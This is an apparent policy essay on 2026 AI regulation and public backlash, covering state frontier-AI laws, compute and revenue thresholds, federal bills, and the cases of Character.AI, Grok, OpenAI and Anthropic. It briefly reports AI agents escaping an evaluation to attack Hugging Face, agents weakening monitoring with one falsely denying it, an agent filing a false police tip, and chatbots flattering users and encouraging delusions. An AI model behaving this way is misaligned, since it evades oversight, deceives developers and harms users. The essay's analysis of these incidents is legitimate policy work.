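Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports by new evaluators, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), but said that evaluators still choose their own methods and reach their own conclusions. Companies can also choose who examines them. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute, while promising wide access to the organisation that had reviewed OpenAI's security incidents.

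Even with these limits, outsiders saw more in 2026 than before. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. The companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed, but METR said they had no editorial control over its report. The dispute in the autumn was over limits on a kind of access that few outsiders had previously had.

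### Facebook after 2014

Other industries have had longer to react to public anger. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw, showing some fewer cheerful posts and others fewer gloomy ones. Those who saw fewer cheerful posts then wrote very slightly gloomier posts. A Facebook researcher and two academics published the result in June 2014, and many people were furious that the company had manipulated users' emotions without asking. The journal printed a statement of concern about the lack of consent.

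A group of ethicists led by Michelle Meyer warned in Nature that the outcry would lead companies to run such experiments in secret. They expected Facebook to keep testing changes to its product, as all such companies do, but to stop sharing what it learned.

In October 2014 Facebook said it had been unprepared for the reaction. It set up an internal panel to review sensitive research, added training for its staff and created a website for its published studies. It also kept publishing research. In 2015 its researchers published a study in Science on how users encountered opposing political views, and in 2023 outside academics published experiments on its news feed during the 2020 election, this time with users who had agreed to take part.

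But Facebook also left a lot of its research unpublished. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal studies, including some on how Instagram affected teenage girls. Companies keep most of their research private anyway, so we can't tell whether Facebook would have published these studies if the reaction in 2014 had been milder.

In September 2025 current and former employees told Congress that Meta, formerly Facebook, had responded to Haugen's leak by having lawyers screen, edit and sometimes block research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues in that part of its business since 2022. If the employees are right, the backlash made the company less willing to study harm or report it.

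### British animal research after 2014

British laboratories that experimented on animals had much better reasons to keep quiet. In the 1990s and 2000s extremists threatened their staff and attacked their property, and for years many institutions said as little as possible out of fear.

By 2014 the danger had lessened, partly because the leaders of the most notorious campaign had gone to prison in 2009. A government poll had found that public support for animal research was falling, a sign that silence was not working. That May, 72 universities, companies, charities and other bodies signed the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research. They promised to explain when, how and why they used animals, to tell the media and the public more, and to report on their progress every year.

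Many signatories now publish the number of animals they use, and some have put filmed tours of their laboratories online. More than 120 organisations have signed, and violence has not returned on its earlier scale. Protests have continued, and in 2021 activists set up a camp outside a beagle-breeding site in Cambridgeshire. Understanding Animal Research, which runs the Concordat, campaigns for animal research, so it is not a neutral judge of the Concordat's success. Critics complain that institutions choose what to show, and prefer to show clean cages rather than painful procedures.

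The British institutions had two advantages that Anthropic lacked in 2025. They spoke together, so no single laboratory stood out for admitting that it used animals, and the police had already dealt with their most dangerous opponents. They also depended on government licences and on money from taxpayers and donors, so losing public support could have ended their work. Facebook needed nobody's permission to run its experiments and lost little by keeping the results private. Most AI companies are closer to Facebook's position, except where customers, investors or the law require them to disclose more.

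## Which developers do AI laws reach, and which do they miss?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require some AI developers to disclose more about their risks than they might choose to. How legislators decide which companies to include matters, because a law that covered only the most famous laboratories could slow the careful companies while leaving the rest alone, as Alexander feared public anger would.

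### Measuring the model, the company or the use

Most frontier AI laws start with the computing power used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations. Models trained with more operations have generally been more capable, and a developer can estimate the number before training begins, so it knows in advance whether a law will apply. But the number measures what went into a model, so it is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is.

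Revenue thresholds in AI laws exempt companies too small to pay for lawyers and compliance staff. Revenue is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are, especially if the company hasn't started selling anything.

Legislators can also regulate a particular use. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers companies that run companion chatbots for people in the state, however small the company or its model, and lets injured users sue. It therefore covered Character.AI, whose revenue was far below the threshold in the frontier laws. But a law on companion chatbots does not cover a model that escapes from a laboratory before anyone has sold it.

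Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would instead cover models based on their capabilities, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. This criterion comes closest to what legislators care about, but a developer can't apply it with confidence until it has trained and tested the model. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause partly because its own tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. The criterion could also reward companies for not testing their models for dangerous capabilities.

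### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers based on both computing power and revenue. The table is based on the text of the California law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the amended RAISE Act bill from the New York State Senate. The New York start date comes from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

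| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also had more than $500 million in revenue, with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
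| Maximum fine, for large frontier developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with a share of the regulator's costs |

California requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents and to publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering basic facts such as the model's intended uses. It also forbids them to mislead people about catastrophic risks or retaliate against safety staff who report dangers. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

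Neither law sets a fine for a smaller frontier developer that ignores its duties. In California, an employee could sue over retaliation, and the attorney general might try using the state's general unfair competition law, as he has against OpenAI.

The laws also let each company decide most of what goes into its safety framework, but the state can fine a large developer that breaks its own. A company that promises more therefore has more ways to break the law. The fine is tiny for the leading developers. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. But plaintiffs and journalists could use an official finding that a company had broken its own safety rules.

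Both states settled on these terms after bargaining. Legislators added the revenue test to spare smaller startups, according to an early California State Assembly committee analysis. According to a later Assembly analysis, concessions to the bill's opponents raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits, and excluded models below the computing threshold. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

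New York's law originally covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The 2026 amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois went further than either state by requiring large AI companies to have an independent audit every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). California had dropped that requirement.

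### Which companies are inside?

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also says that no existing model meets the law's computing threshold, whereas the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought a few did. The accounts could differ because developers rarely publish the number of operations they use. The entries below on computing power are therefore mostly judgements.

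| Developer | Revenue above $500 million? | A model above 10²⁶ operations? | Likely position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google | Yes | Very probably | Full duties |
| Anthropic | Yes | Some, but not most of its 2026 models | Full duties for its largest models |
| Meta, SpaceX's AI division | Yes, counting the parent company | Probably | Full duties |
| IBM | Yes | Probably not | Outside |
| Cohere | No, at about $240 million in 2025 | Probably not | Outside |
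| Allen Institute for AI | No | No | Outside |
| Safe Superintelligence | Probably not | Not disclosed | Light duties at most |

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. If Anthropic counts operations as California's law does, most of the year's Claude models were not "frontier models" under that law.

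Anthropic counts as a frontier developer if even one of its models exceeds the training-compute threshold, but its legal duties apply only to models above that threshold. It publishes system cards for its other models voluntarily. A less forthcoming company that trained as efficiently could release a model of the same quality and publish nothing about it.

The gap is likely to grow. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that needed 10²⁶ operations with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later, and with 10²⁵ after about 15 months. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. By the time New York's law takes effect, an efficient developer could therefore match a model that would only just have qualified when SB 53 was signed, using about a tenth of the computing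 power at which either law applies.

California's legislators expected that the definitions of which developers the law covers would need to change. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust who was covered. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues (2026) list which companies to cover among the main decisions California still faces in putting the law into practice.

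### Why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack

Size was not the reason, since OpenAI is a large developer by any measure. SB 53 requires a report only for four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
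- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to elicit such deception don't count.

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state found the attack did not meet the threshold for reporting. Nobody was hurt, and nothing suggests damage on the scale of a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

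The fourth kind comes closest, because OpenAI's agents escaped a closed environment and used an unauthorised message board. But evading a restriction is not necessarily deceiving the developer, and the escape happened during an evaluation. A lawyer could argue that the exception for tests should not apply, because the evaluation tested hacking rather than deception of OpenAI. The state would still have had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

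The events in OpenAI's October report on monitoring look more like the fourth kind of incident. Agents doing ordinary work inside the company had weakened its monitoring, and one falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that the cause was harmless persistence, which would help it argue that the risk of catastrophe had not increased. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was further from the threshold. It injured nobody, and Anthropic called the agent responsible a "non-frontier research agent", according to *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026). SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

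State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, now thinks it was a mistake to accept a narrower law than SB 1047, his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to report incidents within 72 hours if they increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request. OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the Hugging Face attack fell outside this definition.

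*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that federal law gives companies no general duty to disclose dangerous behaviour they find in testing. They may have to report a breach of personal data, and publicly traded companies may have to report a cybersecurity incident that matters to investors. In October the White House ordered frontier AI companies to disclose known incidents immediately, according to Kahn. Until then, a company that found a minor incident could usually choose whether to tell anyone, so any penalty fell on companies that disclosed.

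### Open-weight releasers

Neither California nor New York exempts open-weight models. Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it, so a large developer would have to publish the same risk assessments as for a closed model. The developer could fully comply, because it would do this work before releasing the weights.

After releasing a model, the developer can't block a criminal's account or fix a fault in copies that people have already downloaded. It can publish a safer version but can't make anyone use it. It may also never learn of an incident, so the deadline for reporting one may never start.

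Governor Kathy Hochul acknowledged part of this problem when she signed New York's law. A developer reporting an incident with a model that an unrelated party had modified could describe the limits of what it knew, according to the memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The law also lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

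Whoever modifies the model may have no duties. Both laws define a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A startup that downloads a frontier model and spends a few thousand dollars removing its safeguards falls outside that definition, even though it controls the altered model and the original developer can't.

American open-weight models have mostly fallen outside these laws because they were trained with too little computation. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, well under half the threshold. OpenAI said its larger open-weight model of August 2025 took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Even if every chip had run at its full rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total would be about 8 × 10²⁴, or 8% of the threshold. The Allen Institute for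 AI is far below both thresholds. New York also exempts academic research by its own accredited colleges, though few could afford to train a frontier model.

Open-weight models can fall below the legal threshold and still be close to the frontier. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, and in late 2026 the gap was still a matter of months. The leading open-weight models were Chinese, so American ones were further behind. Developers of open-weight models are therefore not leading the field, but a dangerous skill that a careful laboratory keeps behind safeguards may soon be available to download. Kahn reports that Sam Altman warned in October of a "coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from open models, though his company competes with them.

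Strict liability could affect developers that release their model weights more than any disclosure rule would. Kahn compares it to the law on dangerous animals such as tigers, but a developer that has released its weights can no longer limit the danger as a tiger's owner can by caging the animal.

Suppose developers are strictly liable for harm their models cause, and a model causes an average of $5 of harm per user. A company with a million paying customers can add $5 to its price. A developer whose model a million people download for free owes the same $5 million but has no sales to cover it. If victims could trace only a tenth of the harm to the model, the developer would owe $500,000. Nvidia could pay either sum out of its chip sales, but the Allen Institute, a nonprofit, would find it harder. Strict liability might therefore discourage the poorest developers most from releasing free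 models, even if their models were the least dangerous, though it would discourage nobody if victims could trace almost none of the harm.

### Startups with money but no revenue

The revenue threshold works as intended for a small company with a small model, but less well for a company that raises billions of dollars and sells nothing. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and planned to release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. Such a company could train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and still count as a smaller frontier developer for years. If it used the model only internally, it would not have to publish the short report, because that duty starts when a developer gives other people access.

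A startup does not become a large developer just by having rich investors. The law counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which means companies under common control. Alphabet, Google's parent, and Nvidia have invested in Safe Superintelligence, but either company's revenue would count only if it controlled the startup. The law also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a startup that sold its first product in January 2027 and earned $5 billion that year would not become a large developer until January 2028.

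Cost would not necessarily keep such a startup from reaching the frontier. An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed would need about 70 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $140 million, which a startup with billions could afford. Most of the cost of competing comes from experiments, data and staff.

Outsiders can't measure how close the secretive startups are to the leaders, because they can't test unreleased models. As a rough guide, the estimate of sixfold annual gains implies that if two companies had equally good methods, the one with a tenth of the computing power would match the other's model about 15 months later. A startup would probably take longer, since the leaders keep their best methods secret, unless it had hired people who knew them. Even Meta, with far more money than any startup, has struggled to catch up. It said in October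 that its Muse Wonder model had reached the frontier, but in November the independent tester Artificial Analysis scored it at 44, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. That comparison did not include Meta's stronger version, Muse Wonder Full.

A startup with few assets has little to lose from a judgment. A well-funded one may also have spent its money by the time a court rules. If it has $3 billion, spends $1 billion a year on computing and staff, and loses a case after three years, the plaintiffs may be able to collect only used chips and a model. Its investors lose what they put in, but are not normally liable for the unpaid damages. A court order to stop would worry such a company more than damages, because it would take effect while the company still had something to lose.

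California's legislators knew that SB 53 left a gap, and acknowledged in its text that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

### Do the rules protect the companies that ask for them?

Many critics of these laws have the opposite worry from Alexander's. They think safety rules help the large laboratories, because only those laboratories can afford to comply. When Amodei proposed federal legislation in November 2026, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has complained that safety rules favour the large laboratories that ask for them. Opponents of the Illinois law said it "picks winners" (Reed, 2026, *Pritzker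 signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*).

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter by requiring developers to monitor models for dangerous behaviour during training and testing and to improve their security. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, reports that Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, thought the cost of these measures could form a "moat" around established companies, though he accepted that the safeguards might be necessary. A year before making this request, OpenAI had told Governor Newsom that large companies could absorb the costs of compliance but startups often could not.

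The argument depends on who has to comply. Suppose the monitoring costs $50 million a year, regardless of company size. That is 0.1% of OpenAI's annual revenue of about $50 billion, but 10% of revenue for a company that has just crossed the $500 million threshold, which would have good reason to complain. If California applied the new duties only to large developers, however, a company below the threshold would pay nothing. Cohere, whose 2025 revenue was less than half the threshold, would gain an advantage over OpenAI.

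SB 53 as it stands does little to keep competitors out. Its main duties apply only to companies that are already large, and they mostly require what the leading laboratories were doing voluntarily. The legislative history doesn't suggest an attempt to burden startups either. A laboratory trying to do that would have wanted a low revenue threshold, but the bill's opponents got the threshold raised fivefold. OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025, and it says its own new safeguards have come at "great cost and delays to frontier research".

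There is better evidence that large companies try to protect themselves from strong regulation. Dropping the audits helped every large developer. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than a rival bill and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. A weak law like this would help a developer by preventing a stricter one, even if it had no effect on that developer's competitors.

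Disclosure rules also have support outside the laboratories. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right place to start. So far, the state laws seem too light either to hold back the large laboratories much, which Alexander might fear, or to protect them much, which Sacks fears.

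### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of them law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has the most developed scheme for deciding which developers it covers. It responds to a June draft, the Great American AI Act, which added a revenue threshold even to the basic definition of a frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That threshold left out developers with too little revenue, a gap that the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* named the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever. The July version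 of the FRONTIER Act closed the gap by requiring any developer that crossed the computing threshold to publish information and report incidents from that day, whatever its revenue. Higher tiers depended on revenue or spending on AI development, so a startup that sold nothing could still reach them through its spending. The top tier, with thresholds of $5 billion and $10 billion, covered roughly five companies, which would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess them.

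That version also let the regulator raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Raising them would keep the law focused on the largest companies as the industry grew. But if training keeps getting more efficient, the computing threshold needs to come down. Trahan has since revised the bill, which is now the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

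Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice. Approval before release suits open-weight models, because no one can stop them after they are released. It would do less about a startup that never released its model, or about a test like the one from which OpenAI's agents escaped.

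The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would apply earlier in a model's development. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced the draft on 19 November. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models both before the companies used them internally and before release. The act could therefore cover a startup with no customers, unless the final thresholds excluded it.

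The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This fits the Hugging Face attack well but open-weight models less well, because a criminal who downloads a model and tells it to attack a hospital intends the attack.

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders under the SAFE AI Act almost at once, but most of the Act would not take effect for 18 months. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, developers will by then need about a fifteenth of today's computing power to build an equally capable model. Any computing threshold that Congress wrote into the bill now could therefore miss many dangerous models by the time the rules took effect.

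## When has public anger hit less careful companies or rewarded careful ones?

Four episodes count against the claim that public backlash restrains careful AI developers more than reckless ones. Character.AI, a companion chatbot startup, collapsed after bereaved parents turned against it, even though it was too small to be covered by California's and New York's frontier laws. Governments on three continents turned against xAI over sexualised images. States sued OpenAI over harm to ordinary ChatGPT users. Many people switched to Claude after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use.

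### Character.AI

Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users, many of whom were teenagers, talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after a breakdown closely tied to his sexual and romantic relationship with one of the chatbots, according to Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. His mother sued that October, and other families followed. In November 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, and in January 2026 it settled several of the lawsuits.

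Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion. The company said the winning bidder had offered just over $32 million for the platform, while Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of its technology and for certain legal claims (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The two payments total about 5% of the old valuation. The court still had to approve the sales at a hearing on 7 and 8 December (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, 2026).

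The lawsuits against Character.AI are hard to reconcile with the idea that startups escape public anger. Families sued the startup ten months before the Raine family sued OpenAI, although OpenAI had far more users. The lawsuits arose from a child's death and a record of his conversations, not from alarming reports the startup had published about itself.

Besides the lawsuits, Character.AI faced safety investigations and copyright disputes, according to 24matins' *Character.AI bradée après sa faillite* (2026). Google had hired away both founders in 2024, and the company must have lost users when it shut minors out of its main product. We can't say how much of the collapse was due to public anger.

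Character.AI is also the wrong kind of startup for testing the fourth step of the claim. It was far from the frontier by the end, so its failure removed no dangerous capabilities from the race. It was also well known to minors, though obscure to adults. The attorneys general of 42 states, who tried to block the sale of its data, say it holds the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million minors' accounts. The company says it will not transfer minors' accounts or data to the buyer.

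Public anger ruined the owners of a careless company, but its chatbots will keep running if the court approves the sale. A buyer in a bankruptcy sale usually takes the assets free of most old claims, so the losses fall on investors and on any victims who had not yet settled.

### The images made with Grok

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real people, including children, to undress them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Governments reacted faster to this than they had to any warning about catastrophic risk.

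| Government | Response in early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | Temporarily blocked Grok |
| Britain | The media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X |
| California | The attorney general opened an investigation and ordered xAI to stop producing the images |
| European Union | The European Commission opened a formal investigation into X |
| France | Prosecutors searched X's offices in Paris |

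X first warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported. It then limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. In mid-January it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and the three Asian countries lifted their blocks within weeks.

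The fix was incomplete. Reuters reporters tested Grok after the announcement and told it that the people in the photographs had not consented. It still produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 requests. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit images still on the platform. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its inquiry in October.

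There is little sign that any of this slowed xAI's work on new models. In early January, during the outcry, the company announced that it had raised $20 billion. SpaceX bought xAI in February, and xAI released a new version of Grok the same month. Most of xAI's founders had left by the spring, and Musk said he was rebuilding the company because it had not been built right the first time. The company was in real trouble, but he didn't attribute that to regulators.

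The possible fines were also small compared with the money xAI had just raised. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. If X takes in about $3 billion a year, the maximum would be $300 million, or 1.5% of what xAI raised. American officials were also divided. Two days before California opened its investigation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would put Grok on its networks.

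This case is mixed evidence for the claim. Anger did fall on xAI, the American company with the worst safety grades, which is not what the first step of the claim predicts. But xAI gave up only one feature, slowly and in part, and carried on. It seems to have had little of the capacity for shame that Alexander's argument relied on.

### Why did the states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT?

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it named Sam Altman as a defendant too. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the attorney general's office also mentioned a criminal investigation, which prosecutors had opened after reading ChatGPT conversations by a gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in 2025.

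Eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but used the same lawyers, and their complaints share long passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Texas has since sued too (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). The states mostly rely on consumer protection law. They accuse OpenAI of telling people that ChatGPT was safe while the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached users to hurt themselves or others.

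OpenAI's conduct, its openness and its number of users could each explain why the states chose it.

Florida Attorney General Uthmeier's *Complaint* (2026) repeats the Raine family's allegation that OpenAI rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o. It adds that five people whose stories it tells all used that model. Besides Adam Raine, they include Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager who died after ChatGPT told him he could safely combine kratom with Xanax, and Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT convinced that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. A faulty model would explain the pattern, but GPT-4o was also the standard model in ChatGPT for more than a year, so we would expect many of the victims from that period to have used it even if it wasn't faulty.

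The sources Florida cites help us judge how much OpenAI's openness mattered. The factual part of the complaint has 128 footnotes. Two cite documents in which OpenAI admitted a fault. In a 2023 technical report, it conceded that GPT-4 might give advice on committing crimes, and in a 2025 post, it discussed the model's excessive flattery. About ten cite OpenAI's advertising, help pages and product launches, which Florida quotes to show that the company promised too much. Most of the others cite journalists, researchers and private lawsuits.

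In Florida's case against OpenAI, Uthmeier's factual allegations even omit one of the company's most damaging disclosures. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That estimate would have been strong evidence that the company knew about the danger.

Uthmeier relied much more on former insiders. He quotes Jan Leike, who led a team at OpenAI working on the control of future AI systems and said when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Uthmeier also alleges that OpenAI promised this team 20% of its computing power and gave it 1% or 2%. A company that had never hired safety researchers would have had no such promise to break and fewer disillusioned experts to quote. This gives the claim some support, although the penalty is for hiring safety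 researchers and then disappointing them, not for publishing their results.

The number of users probably matters most. The states say ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). The attorneys general could also copy their recent success against Meta, which had agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement over harm to teenagers on Facebook and Instagram. Many of the claims against OpenAI resemble the ones Meta settled. It makes sense for a state with limited staff to sue the market leader first, whether or not that company's product is worse than the others.

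Size can't be the whole explanation, since Character.AI was much smaller and families sued it first. In March 2026 a father also sued Google over the suicide of his adult son, who had become deluded while talking to Gemini. In all these cases, a user came to harm after long conversations with a chatbot. OpenAI has the most users, so it will have the most such cases even if its safeguards are no worse than average.

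Politics may have played a part too. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans, and *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) contrasts the eight with the 42 who sued Meta in 2023. OpenAI replied that it wanted policies for the entire industry and "not just one company".

At the press conference, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, used Altman's candour against him. She quoted him telling Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI, and said that she and her colleagues refused to accept it. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) also quotes her complaint that companies were using children as "lab rats" in a race for the most users. But Altman had given the interview only ten days earlier, too late to have prompted coordinated lawsuits by eight states.

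The suits have not yet produced a ruling, and the sums at stake are uncertain. Arkansas, a state of about three million people, is seeking $10,000 per violation (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*), so 100,000 violations would come to $1 billion. OpenAI was facing around 80 injury and state lawsuits by mid-October, plus 29 over copyright, according to an unofficial count in *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

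Public pressure seems to have made OpenAI more careful with teenagers. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, the month after the Raine family sued, and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers two months after Florida sued. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

The states also make demands unrelated to teenagers. Arkansas is asking for a pause in testing advanced models. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states want to restrict work on self-improving AI until OpenAI can show that such AI is aligned with human values. Idaho writes of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

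The attack on Hugging Face helps explain this. 1430 KASI's *Iowa, 14 Other States Asking for Transparency, Accountability, From Open AI* (2026) reported that Iowa was among the 15 states that had demanded answers about it in August. The harm to children gave these states a familiar kind of case, and they added their newer worries to it. If a court granted such an order, anger about a consumer product would slow frontier research. But the order would bind only OpenAI, and if you consider OpenAI one of the more careful companies, that is the outcome Alexander feared.

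### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to agree. Amodei refused two days later.

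The government punished Anthropic quickly. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a supply chain risk, and three days later his department ordered Claude removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). The ban also covers defence contractors' work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's two designations in separate courts because they were made under different laws, and the courts reached different results. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, ruling that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory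 Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the government considered authorised.

This is the clearest case in 2026 of an American company suffering for its restraint, but the punishment came from a government that wanted fewer restrictions, not from public backlash. The ruling gives other companies a reason not to insist on restrictions. An official who wanted AI companies to be less careful could do this again without help from protesters, plaintiffs or the press.

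The direct loss was small, since Anthropic takes in the full value of the Pentagon contract in little more than a day at its third-quarter revenue rate. Nervous customers were a bigger risk, and the company told the court in San Francisco that it might lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. Its revenue still grew very fast, though nobody can say how much faster it would have grown without the designation.

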